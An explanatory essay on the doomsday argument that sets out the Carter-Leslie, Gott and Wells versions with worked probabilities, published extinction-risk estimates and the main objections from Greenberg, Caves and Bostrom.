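# The doomsday argument as a way of estimating the risk of human extinction

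## How can a birth rank change the odds of extinction, and what odds did Leslie reach?

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long humanity will last. It starts from a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, which is about 117 billion for someone born now. If humanity survives for hundreds of thousands of years, or spreads to other planets, people alive today will have been among the very earliest humans. Proponents think we should be reluctant to believe this about ourselves. They conclude that humanity will probably not last very long, or at least that an early end is more likely than we would otherwise have thought.

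The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) credits the first clear statement in print, from 1989, to John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada who went on to write more about the argument than anyone else. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in 1993. Gott's version works differently, and all the numbers in this section come from the Carter-Leslie version.

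### From numbered balls to numbered people

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered from 1 upward. You don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that number is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. If you first thought each urn equally likely to be the small one, you should now be 99.999% sure that it is the left one.

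Carter and Leslie treat a birth rank like the number on the ball. The two urns correspond to two hypotheses: Doom Soon, in which humanity ends within a few centuries, and Doom Late, in which it lasts far longer and grows far more numerous. A low birth rank favours Doom Soon, which has fewer people in total, just as a low-numbered ball favours the urn with fewer balls.

Nobody drew you out of an urn, though, so the analogy needs an extra premise. Leslie put it loosely: unless something suggests otherwise, people should assume that their place in history is "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom's more exact version is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers of some kind, past, present and future. Take the observers to be humans, and suppose that N humans will ever live. Then the probability of having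 any particular birth rank r is

$$P(r \mid N) = \frac{1}{N} \quad \text{if } r \le N, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The rest is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability of a hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account is its prior probability, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

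$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other.

Suppose Doom Soon means 200 billion total births and Doom Late means 20 trillion. At roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in a little over six centuries and the larger in about 150,000 years. Suppose also that you give Doom Soon a prior probability of 5%, based on risks such as wars, plagues and asteroids. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Your birth rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion under Doom Soon and 1 in 20 trillion under Doom Late, so the likelihood ratio is 100 in favor of Doom Soon. The posterior odds are 100 to 19, which raises the probability of Doom Soon from 5% to 84%.

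The posterior probability of Doom Soon depends on the prior and the ratio between the two totals. The exact birth rank makes no difference, as long as it is low enough to fit both hypotheses. Leslie and Bostrom used a figure of 50 or 60 billion humans so far, and more recent estimates of 117 billion give the same answer. The table shows the probability for a few combinations of prior and ratio.

| Prior for Doom Soon | Doom Late 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
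|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

Considering only two hypotheses also inflates the probability of Doom Soon. If Doom Soon (200 billion births) keeps its 5% prior, but 2 trillion births gets 45% and 20 trillion only 50%, the posterior for Doom Soon is 50% instead of 84%, because much of the probability now rests on the less drastic future of 2 trillion. The argument therefore gives no single probability of extinction. Bostrom insists in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the prior has to come from an empirical assessment of the threats to human survival, and that the birth rank only adjusts it.

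In his book, Leslie answers the objection that people don't discover their birth ranks as they would the number on a ball, because they have always known roughly when they were born. He uses a thought experiment that Bostrom retells. You are in an isolation chamber, have forgotten your rank, and are considering two hypotheses, that few people will ever live and that many will. If you learned that your rank was higher than the total on the first hypothesis, that would prove that many will live. Learning that your rank is low must therefore count at least somewhat in favour of few. Otherwise you would know in advance that the news could only move your opinion towards many, and you should already have changed it. Someone who forgets their rank and then relearns it has the same information as someone who never forgot it, and Bostrom holds that both should assign the same probabilities.

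### Five per cent, thirty per cent, forty per cent

In *The end is nigh*, published in Times Higher Education a few weeks before his book *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) wrote that he was at first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. After considering the dangers in the light of Carter's argument, he raised it to 40%, which left humans with "little more than a half chance" of surviving that long.

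Leslie called the 5% a "guesstimate" but gave reasons for it. Nuclear weapons remained after the Soviet Union collapsed and were spreading to poorer countries. A state might engineer a disease by gene splicing, vaccinate its own people and find that the vaccine failed. Loss of the ozone layer could kill the ocean phytoplankton that much other life depends on, and methane from warming land and seabeds could drive a runaway greenhouse effect. He cited myxomatosis as an example of natural disease, since it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it reached Australia. He added stranger possibilities, such as a particle accelerator that upsets the vacuum of space, self-copying nanomachines, and the replacement of humans by computers. He said several artificial intelligence researchers thought this replacement might be a good thing.

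*Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996) is a review of Leslie's book by Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford. Bracewell complained that Leslie had catalogued the risks in detail, declined to combine their probabilities mathematically, and then reported only what he "feels inclined to say". He pointed out that an actuary would have calculated a combined risk year by year. The complaint is fair, although most of the inputs would also have been guesses. The main benefit of such a calculation would have been to show readers which danger contributed most to the total, which they cannot tell from Leslie's 5%.

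Leslie's final figure in the book differs from the one in the article. In the book, he puts the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of about 30%. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports a private communication in which Leslie explained that the 30% already includes the doomsday argument and that his estimate without it was 5%. The book's and article's figures were published within weeks of each other but differ by ten points, which suggests that neither is precise.

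Both changes in probability are surprisingly small. The likelihood ratios they imply are calculated here and are not Leslie's own. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3. To raise the probability from 5% to 40%, the birth rank must favour Doom Soon by a factor of 19 × 2/3, or about 13. For the book's 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, the factor is about 8.

Leslie's descriptions of the future imply far larger factors. He wrote in the article that if humanity ended in the next century, roughly one in ten of all humans would have been alive at the same time as you and me. If it survived for many more centuries at its present size, the share might be one in 10,000, and if it colonised the galaxy, fewer than one in ten million. Comparing the first share with the other two gives likelihood ratios of a thousand and at least a million, which would have raised a 5% prior to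 98% and more than 99.99%. Leslie went only to 30% or 40%, so he must have thought the argument was much weaker than it appeared.

### A future that may not be settled yet

According to Smith, Leslie said his figure for the risk of extinction was no higher than 30% because he believed the universe "may well be indeterminist to a significant extent".

The likelihood 1/N requires a definite N, the number of humans who will ever live. If the course of the world is already determined, that number exists even though nobody knows it, like the number of balls in an urn when you draw one. But if an urn holds ten balls, you draw number 7, and only afterwards does somebody toss a coin to decide whether to add another 999,990, your 7 is no evidence about the coin. If humanity's survival depends on events that nothing in the present has fixed, our position may be more like this second case. Leslie writes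 in the abstract of *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997) that there may then be no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about how many humans will ever have existed.

Leslie thought the argument kept some force even in an indeterministic world, where it should still caution us against believing that a long future for humanity is "as good as determined". This limited claim seems right. Someone who regards a galactic future as practically certain is treating N as fixed and enormous, so birth rank bears on that belief in the usual way.

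A crude model, again not Leslie's, shows roughly how the discount changes the numbers. It assumes a one-in-four chance that the future is already settled, and applies a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in that case and no shift otherwise. A 5% prior then becomes about 28%, close to the figure in the book. Raising the ratio to a million adds only half a percentage point, whereas raising the chance of a settled future to one in two takes the result above 50%. Under this model, Leslie's final figure depends much more on his opinion about determinism than on how many people have been born.

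Bostrom rejects the qualification in a footnote to his chapter, and an example he gave a year earlier makes the disagreement clearer. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001), he imagines that a quantum event with even chances decides whether there will have been 200 billion people or 200 trillion. He concludes that someone with a birth rank of 60 billion should be highly confident of the smaller number. He takes the probabilities to describe a thinker's uncertainty, and a thinker can be uncertain about N whether or not it is already physically determined.

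Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, describes a case where that consistency conflicts with physics. A single quantum event will either destroy humanity at once or spare it, and well-confirmed physical law gives each outcome a probability of one half. A believer in the doomsday argument has to assign some other probability. Northcott thinks the argument would lower the probability of destruction. In Leslie's Bayesian form it would raise it, because immediate destruction means a smaller total number of humans, but either shift contradicts the physics. Leslie's discount looks less arbitrary in light of this case, though it may not go far enough. If a birth rank should not alter the odds of a quantum event that has yet to happen, it is hard to see why it should alter the odds of any other undetermined disaster.

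Leslie became more cautious in later work. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he described the world as "probably indeterministic" and allowed that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he thought that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

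### Greenberg's objection

In a 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Mark Greenberg accepted the reasoning about balls in urns but argued that it is valid only under conditions that the human case does not meet.

One of them is random selection. Suppose that balls 11 to 100, if the urn contains them, are so heavy that they always sink out of reach. Drawing ball 3 is then no evidence of whether they are there. Nobody has picked, or could pick, a human being by a method that gives every past, present and future person an equal chance. Anyone considering the doomsday argument today was bound to be someone alive today. Leslie had argued that if everyone bet on not being exceptionally early, most would win. Greenberg replied that proportions in a population need not match the probabilities for any individual in it. For example, a larger share of Floridians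 than Georgians may die each year because more Floridians are old, even though moving to Florida would lower anyone's risk.

Greenberg's other condition is that the ball you draw must be one that would certainly have been in the urn even if the urn had held fewer balls. Suppose the small urn contains ten balls picked at random from those numbered 1 to 100. Ball 3 then has a one-in-ten chance of being in the urn and, if it is there, a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so its overall chance of being drawn is one in a hundred. Its chance is the same in an urn with all hundred balls, so drawing it is not evidence for either urn.

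Applied to people, this becomes a dilemma. If you could have had any birth rank among trillions, you might never have existed if Doom Soon were true, so your existence favours Doom Late by as much as your low rank favours Doom Soon. If instead you would have been among the first hundred billion whatever happened later, your rank was not random, and it is equally likely on both hypotheses.

Leslie answered that merely possible people don't count. He wrote that the only relevant probability is that of finding oneself in the twentieth century given that one has been born. Bostrom illustrates this view with a coin toss in which God creates ten humans on heads and one on tails. Leslie thinks that if you find yourself alive, you should still give heads a probability of one half, since you could not have observed anything else. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie maintained that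 a vast future population would make you "exceptionally early" even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg thought this begged the question, and he seems to be right. If you could not have been born at any other time, then saying you are unlikely to be early only means that many people are unlikely to come after you.

Bostrom has a better reply, which is that the self-sampling assumption is a rule about how confident to be and doesn't claim that anything ever shuffled people across the centuries. Someone with amnesia who hears that there will be 200 billion humans in all has no reason to favour any one position over another, and the "as if" requires nothing more. The Florida example is true but irrelevant, because it concerns objective chances. In the dilemma, Greenberg in effect relies on the self-indication assumption, the separate rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses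 on which more observers exist. That rule would cancel the shift exactly, but Bostrom rejects it on other grounds.

The same reply can be made to *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (Sober 2003), which treats the sampling assumptions as empirical claims, tests some of their consequences and finds them disconfirmed. If the assumption is a rule for setting one's confidence, there is no physical sampling process to test. But such a rule still needs a justification, and Bostrom concedes a gap in his. To compel a sceptic, one would have to describe a situation in which the sceptic has all the ordinary evidence about war, disease and asteroids, does not know their own birth rank, and agrees that every rank is equally likely. The best candidate he examines adds a million alien species, so that people cannot know their rank among all observers. It fails because they would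 still know their rank among humans. Bostrom allows that, until someone finds a better case, a person who does not find the assumption persuasive is free not to accept it.

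## How did Gott get from the age of our species to a range for its future?

Leslie had to guess a prior probability before he could use his birth rank, but Richard Gott's version of the argument requires only the age of the thing whose future is in question. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) traced the idea to his visit to the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969. The wall was eight years old, and he knew little about East-West relations. But he had not come to see it go up or come down, so he assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment of its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being somewhere in the middle half of its lifetime. At the beginning of the middle half, the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

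Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Nature, 1993) and called it the delta t argument. The Copernican principle is the assumption that one's location is unlikely to be special. Astronomers apply it to the Earth's place in space, and Gott extended it to the present moment.

### From an age to a range

Let a be the present age of the thing and T its total lifetime, so that a fraction f = a/T of the lifetime has gone. The only premise is that f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The time remaining is

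$$T - a = a\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

In the Nature paper Gott raised the confidence level from 50% to 95%, the usual scientific standard. There is a 95% chance that f lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. If f is 1/40, the time remaining is 39a. If f is 39/40, it is a/39. So with 95% confidence

$$\frac{a}{39} < T - a < 39a$$

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Gott divided that age by 39 to get 5,100 years and multiplied it by 39 to get 7.8 million years, the lower and upper ends of his range for how much longer the species will last.

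The premise also gives the chance that something ends within a given time. It ends within the next y years if T is less than a + y, which means that f is greater than a/(a + y). Since f is uniform,

$$P(\text{end within } y) = \frac{y}{a+y}$$

Setting y equal to a gives one half, so everything has an even chance of ending before it doubles its age.

Gott thought it significant that his range resembles the lifetimes of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) separately used the average lifetime of a mammal species, 2 million years, to calculate that a random mammal species has between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left, and he called the similarity "sobering".

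### Years or births

By this formula, the risk of extinction in the next century is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%. Over five centuries it is 0.25%, far below the 30% or 40% that Leslie reached.

The result is very different if a and y count births instead of years. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and at 130 million births a year the next century will add 13 billion. The risk for the century is then 13/(117 + 13), or 10%. Over five centuries it is 36%, which is between Leslie's two figures.

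The two answers differ by a factor of 200 because births are concentrated near the present. Spread evenly over 200,000 years, 117 billion births would come to about 585,000 a year, and the present rate is more than 200 times that. At today's rate, all the births in history would take only 900 years, so humanity is in effect 900 years old when its age is measured in births. The table applies Gott's formula to both counts and holds births at 130 million a year.

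| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| Effective age of humanity | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| Risk in the next century | 0.05% | 10% |
| Even chance of ending within | 200,000 years | 900 years |
| 95% chance of ending within | 3.8 million years | 17,100 years |
| Gott's 95% range | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,100 years |

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom argues for measuring our position in births rather than years. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should expect to live in a crowded century rather than a sparsely populated one, because more people are born in it. Every position is equally likely only on a "population clock", which advances one unit with each birth. The choice matters because the 8 billion people alive now are about 7% of everyone born so far, yet nearly all of them were born in the last 0.05% of the species' years.

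Gott acknowledged in his 1997 article that you are likely to live in a century with a high population, because most people are born in such periods. If so, a random person does not live in a random year, and the premise behind the range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years is false. The reassuring match with how long other mammal species last also disappears, because the upper limit calculated from births is 35,100 years.

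The table's figure of 17,100 years also appears in Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, from June 2026. The article puts all of the 5% chance of error at the early end, which gives a 95% chance that your birth rank is more than a twentieth of the final total. The total is then less than 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting the 117 billion already born and dividing by 130 million births a year leaves 17,100 years. This is an upper limit, though a reader of the headline could easily take it for a forecast. The same assumptions give an even chance that humanity ends within 900 years.

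The science writer William Poundstone usually answers the question of how long humanity has left with a median estimate of 760 years. *The doomsday calculation* (Poundstone, 2019) describes this as a prediction from the birth clock "translated into years". At the median, as many people are still to be born as have been born so far. At 131 million births a year, matching about 100 billion past births would take about 760 years, and matching 117 billion would take about 900. Poundstone at first thought the argument "completely nuts" but now finds no error in Gott's version. He adds that anyone who takes nuclear war, bioterrorism and AI seriously may think even odds of lasting another 760 years rather good.

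Any date calculated from births depends on a forecast of the birth rate, which the argument doesn't provide. If births fell to half their present rate and stayed there, 900 years would become 1,800. Bostrom used an older count of 60 billion births, which gives a 95% range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more. Assuming a steady population of 12 billion and lifespans of 80 years, he found a 75% chance that humanity would end within 1,200 years. But he noted that if the population shrank drastically, or people lived far longer, the same range of births would be compatible with humanity surviving for millions of years.

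### The galaxy and the machines

Gott himself used the number of people, rather than the age of the species, when he considered space colonisation. He estimated that colonising the galaxy would multiply the human population by about a billion. He put the odds of this happening at about one in a billion, because it would mean that you were born among the first billionth of all humans.

One in a billion is the chance that a random human would be born this early if humanity colonised the galaxy. Calculating the chance of colonisation itself also requires a prior, but even a very optimistic one leaves that chance small. Suppose you start out 99% sure that humanity will fill the galaxy, and give the remaining 1% to a total not much larger than the number of humans born so far. Being born this early is about a billion times less likely if humanity fills the galaxy, so the probability that it will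 do so falls to about one in ten million. The pessimism comes almost entirely from the assumption that you are a random member of all humans who will ever live.

Gott's method gives better odds to more modest plans for settling space. In the 2007 paper, he counted the planets on which humans are ever born. You were born on the first, and if your position in the list is random, there is a 50% chance that the list has at least two entries. He concluded that settling another planet is realistic but far from assured, and he urged a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, the age of human spaceflight when he was writing. The calculation counts an outpost with a few thousand births the same as a second Earth with trillions, so the choice of unit again determines the result.

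Some people expect current technology to save the species by producing more durable successors, such as intelligent machines. Gott replied that if a discovery guaranteed a billion-year future, a billion years of observers would follow it, and you would probably be one of them. Anyone who believes in such a discovery must therefore ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

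Whether it is surprising that you are not an intelligent machine depends on the reference class, the set of observers of which you consider yourself a random member. If the class includes intelligent machines, a long machine future would make you extraordinarily early, so Gott's reasoning counts against that future as it does against a galaxy full of humans. If the class excludes them, it is no surprise that you are not one, and the argument predicts only that humans will stop being born, which could happen because thriving machines replace them.

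### Testing the rule on Broadway

Nobody can check a forecast about the species, so Gott tried the rule on things that end sooner. On 27 May 1993, the day Nature published his paper, he listed the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then open in New York and found out how long each had been running. By November 1997, 36 had closed, all within the 95% range. By the time of the 2007 paper, 40 had closed, again all within the range. *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open for 757 days and ran for another 101. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, fairly close to the rule's upper limit of 936.

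The rule's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the top of Gott's range is about 1,500 times the bottom. For *Cats*, the range ran from 100 days to 415 years. Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, remarked in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that anyone could write down an interval that wide without any analysis and have the same success. He looked instead at the probabilities that the rule gives to very long futures. In November 1999, when *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 68 years, but it closed less than ten months later.

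Gott's forecast for the Chicago White Sox has the same weakness. In 1996 the baseball team had not won a World Series since 1917, and he gave a 95% chance that its next win would come between 1999 and 5077. It won in 2005, and he counted this as a success. But Caves (2008), in a sequel also titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculated that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. Assuming that all 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year would have given 26%.

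A better test used the 313 heads of state and government who were in office on the day the Nature paper was published. By 2003 Gott could check the predictions for 312 of them. The rule was right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%. The failures matter more than the successes because predictions made with 95% confidence should be wrong about one time in twenty, as these were.

Gott's data on leaders, though, confirm only a claim about a whole group. He took everyone in office on a certain day, however long they had served, and about 95% turned out to be in the middle 95% of their terms. This doesn't show that the rule gives the right odds for a particular leader once you know how long that leader has served. Caves compares it with a crowd at a baseball game. About half of the people there are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old spectator doesn't have an even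 chance of reaching 120.

### Caves's dogs

Caves proposed a bet to separate the two claims. In December 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet 1,000 dollars on each dog that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott could expect to win 3,000 dollars overall. Gott told Physics World, in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), "I don't do bets", and said that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

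Gott later wrote that the oldest dogs are "special by definition" and that the rule should do well across all 24 dogs. He was probably right about the 24, but he conceded a lot with this defence, because his forecasts for the Berlin Wall and for *Homo sapiens* each concern a single thing whose age he knew.

Caves attributes the mistake in the delta t argument to a missing step. Suppose a country builds equal numbers of two kinds of wall, one lasting 10 years and the other 100, and a tourist visits the site of a past, present or future wall on a random date. If she finds the wall standing, it is ten times as likely to be the durable kind, because durable walls stand for ten times as long. She then learns that it is eight years old. A random moment in a wall's life is ten times as likely to be in its eighth year if the wall lasts 10 years rather than 100, so its age favours the short-lived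 kind by a factor of ten. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even again. She can conclude from the wall's age only that it did not fall sooner. Gott's argument includes only the second factor.

Bostrom had made the same criticism in 1997. It resembles Greenberg's dilemma about birth ranks, in which the evidence from existing at all cancels the evidence from being early. The criticism seems decisive for walls and dogs but less so for humanity, because the tourist could have arrived before the wall went up or after it fell, whereas no human can observe human history from outside it. Getting the first factor for our own species requires the self-indication assumption, which Bostrom and Leslie reject. Gott agreed that a species that exists now is probably longer-lived than the typical intelligent species, but he answered that anyone who estimates humanity's prospects by looking at humanity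 has already allowed for this.

### What we know besides the age

Caves's other objection, which applies to humanity whichever way that dispute goes, is that the rule leaves out everything known about how long things of a given kind last. Under the rule, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday has a one-in-three chance of living to 150. In another of his examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that it has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives him a two-in-three chance of at least ten more minutes, although he knows he has exactly ten.

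Gott accepted that the rule doesn't work everywhere. You can't use it at a friend's wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, because you are there to witness its beginning. He also excluded the universe as a whole, because observers appeared only long after it began. And he accepted that actuarial data, meaning records of how long similar things have lasted, can improve a forecast. When his paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more. Taking the terms of earlier presidents into account narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limits on a president's term and the odds of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out.

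Gott thinks the rule suits humanity because there are no such records for intelligent species. In Bayesian terms, the rule follows from the self-sampling likelihood of 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, and a prior proportional to 1/T, which gives every tenfold range of lifetimes equal probability, from decades to billions of years. Multiplying the two and discarding lifetimes shorter than the current age a gives a probability density of a/T², so the chance of lasting beyond a + y is a/(a + y), as before. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that Gott's reasoning and most Bayesian analyses lead to effectively the same conclusion, that the total number of humans is probably not vastly greater than one's birth rank.

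The even spread is a reasonable way to represent ignorance. Gott borrows an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. Knowing nothing else, the astronaut should expect a geyser that started ten minutes ago to stop sooner than one that started ten years ago. Caves agrees that Gott's rule is the best available when one can't identify any time scale.

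We know more about humanity's prospects than its age. Bostrom imagines a member of a terrorist group that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has already loaded the explosives into a truck. It would be absurd for this person to forecast the monument's future from its age of nearly 4,000 years. Bostrom argues that Gott must either ignore such information, which is foolish, or restrict the rule to cases where there is none, which excludes the human species. Gott replies that any prior for humanity would rest on "speculation alone". But we have at least rough knowledge of some dangers, and the rule has no way to use it. It treats 200,000 years of survival as equally informative about every threat, although nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of those years.

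## How did Wells and Simpson arrive at a yearly risk?

Willard Wells, a theoretical physicist, thought that the doomsday argument was flawed but could be repaired. In *Apocalypse When?*, Wells (2009) kept a formula like Gott's but measured humanity's past in different units. He thought the future was too unpredictable to simulate individual dangers and add up the results.

### Four routes to one formula

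Wells fitted his survival formula to records of how long business firms and stage shows last. He also derived it from uncertainty about hazard rates, from the assumption that an observer arrives at a random moment, and from Bayesian theory. The formula's simplest form, which Gott also used, gives something that has lasted a years a chance a/(a + y) of lasting y more.

The derivation from hazard rates is the most interesting, because Gott's argument has nothing like it. A hazard rate is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. Suppose the rate is a constant λ, but you have no idea what it is, so you treat every value as equally likely. At a rate of λ, the chance of surviving a years is $e^{-\lambda a}$. Having survived that long is therefore evidence that the rate is low, and Bayes' rule turns the flat prior into a probability density of $a e^{-\lambda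 a}$. To get the chance of lasting y more years, average over all the rates that λ might have:

$$P(\text{last } y \text{ more}) = \int_0^\infty a e^{-\lambda a}\, e^{-\lambda y}\, d\lambda = \frac{a}{a+y}$$

Something that has lasted *a* years has an average hazard rate of 1/*a* per year, so after 100 years its risk of ending in the next year is about 1%.

This derivation doesn't use birth ranks or random observers. Someone who rejects the self-sampling assumption, or who thinks every choice of reference class is arbitrary, can still accept every step. Greenberg's objections about how people come to have their birth ranks don't apply to it.

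The flat prior is a strong assumption, though, because it makes a rate between 10% and 100% a year ten times as likely as one between 1% and 10%. With a prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates somewhat more, the chance of doubling one's age rises from 50% to 71%. If you give every tenfold range of rates the same probability, nearly all the probability moves to rates close to zero, and you have to set a minimum rate to get a forecast. The pessimism in this derivation comes from the prior, whereas Gott's comes from the assumption that we are at a random point in humanity's lifetime.

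Another weakness of the records of firms and shows is that Wells chose them from many possible data sets. When he presented the book at the University of California, San Diego, in October 2009, Jake Whitehill, a graduate student in computer science, called the talk "nonsense". Whitehill said Wells could have used millions of other data sets that would have invalidated his conclusion, according to a news article also titled *Apocalypse When?* (Popescu, 2009). Wells chose firms and shows because, like the human race, they have no fixed lifespan and their members can keep them going after individuals have died.

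But civilisations also fit that description, and at least one set of records about them has a different pattern. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Tony Harper found that agrarian civilisations follow a Type II survivorship curve, which means their death rate is the same at every age. If half of those remaining fell every 200 years, a 400-year-old civilisation would have a 25% chance of lasting another 400 years, and a 100-year-old one would have a 71% chance of lasting another 100. Wells's formula gives 50% in both cases.

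The curves probably differ because weak shows close quickly and leave the durable ones running, so a show's age is some evidence of its quality. Whitehill was right that the choice of data matters. Wells would reply that his formula is the best prediction for anyone who doesn't know the law governing a process. But then the records of firms and shows add little to his argument, because we can't learn from them whether humanity's survival follows the same law as theirs.

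### Counting people-centuries

If a is the age of the species, taken as 200,000 years, the formula gives a risk of 1/200,000, or 0.0005%, a year. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the same likelihood, $e^{-\lambda a}$, to study extinction from natural causes. They ruled out rates above about 0.007% a year. At that rate, our chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about one in a million.

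Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists Wells's figure as a 0.3–0.4% risk of extinction per year as of 2009, which is about 700 times higher than 0.0005%.

Much of the difference comes from his unit, the people-century, which is one person living for a hundred years. Wells told his audience in San Diego that "our world changed forever" around 1950, as population and technology surged. A year with billions of people exposes the species to more man-made hazards than a year with a few million. A clock that counts people-centuries runs slowly through prehistory and fast today because there are far more people now. It resembles the birth clock of the previous section, except that longer lives also add to the count.

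Natural hazards don't depend on population in this way. An asteroid, for example, is no more likely to hit a crowded planet. Wells therefore treated natural and man-made hazards separately, a situation he called double jeopardy. If two hazards are independent, the chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each. With a 200,000-year record, the chance of surviving natural hazards for the next century is 99.95%. At a risk of 0.35% a year, the chance of surviving man-made hazards over the same period is about 70%, and multiplying by 99.95% barely changes it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, which carries Wells's biography, describes purely natural hazards as "practically negligible" beside man-made ones.

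### Whose half-life?

In San Diego, Wells also gave a half-life of 8.6 billion people-centuries and odds of about 7 to 3 that our species will survive for many centuries. Popescu attributes the half-life to the human race, but this is very hard to reconcile with the odds. At the 2009 population of 6.8 billion, 8.6 billion people-centuries would take about 126 years, and at today's population a little over a century. If humanity had an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of lasting many centuries could not be 70%.

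The numbers fit together much better if the half-life is that of civilisation. Under Wells's formula, a half-life of 126 years means a current risk of 1/126, or about 0.8% a year. Suppose this is the risk that civilisation collapses and leaves survivors, while the risk of outright extinction is 0.35% a year. If the two risks stay in proportion, extinction comes first in 0.35/(0.35 + 0.8), or about 30%, of cases and collapse in the other 70%, giving odds of 7 to 3. This reconstruction is not Wells's own, and it works only if a collapse permanently removes the danger of extinction.

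Wells's later book, *Prospects for Human Survival*, also supports this reading. According to *Book Review*, a blog post by a member of the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board, Wells gives "our technological civilization" a half-life of only 20 to 50 years, mainly because of AI, unless people intervene. The reviewer thought Wells exaggerated the danger from AI, since truly independent thinking machines might remain science fiction.

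The formula alone can't have produced the shorter half-life. Under a/(a + y), the half-life equals the length of the past, so it should grow with every year that civilisation survives. Wells's estimate fell by more than half, presumably because he had become more worried about AI. The change may have been sensible, but it relied on a judgement about a particular danger, the sort of input he had wanted to do without.

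### Would a collapse save the species?

Wells ended his talk by arguing that the survival of our species depends on "some cataclysm that wipes out civilization". He said such an event might kill four billion people but would probably save the species, because it would also destroy the technology humans could use to wipe themselves out.

His long-run odds depend heavily on this claim. At a constant 0.35% a year, the risk of extinction reaches 30% in about a century, which is all the long-run risk he allowed. Under the formula, the chance of survival also approaches zero as y grows, so it can't stay at 70% unless something makes the danger almost disappear.

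For a collapse to do that, some people would have to survive it, and their descendants would have to stay without dangerous technology or handle it better the second time. Luisa Rodriguez investigated whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, and she treats indefinite technological stagnation as a separate question. Wells needs a favourable answer to both. If survivors always rebuilt and faced the same odds again, the collapse would only postpone the danger, and the chance of getting through two such periods would be 70% of 70%, or 49%, and through three it would be 34%.

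Permanent stagnation would avoid this, but it conflicts with Wells's view of survival. In *Apocalypse how?*, the last chapter of the book, Wells (2010) puts the chance of long-term survival at roughly 70% and says this implies lasting long enough to colonise the solar system and perhaps the galaxy. That requires advanced technology, so the survivors would have to rebuild, and Wells needs a reason to think they would be much safer than we are. Memory of the disaster might make them more careful, but it might also fade over the centuries that rebuilding could take.

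The 70% is also hard to compare with other estimates, because cyborgs and other conscious artificial descendants count as survivors. It may not be independent of Leslie's estimate either. In the passage that Aird quotes, Leslie called his own 70% "encouragingly high", and Wells used the same phrase for the same number.

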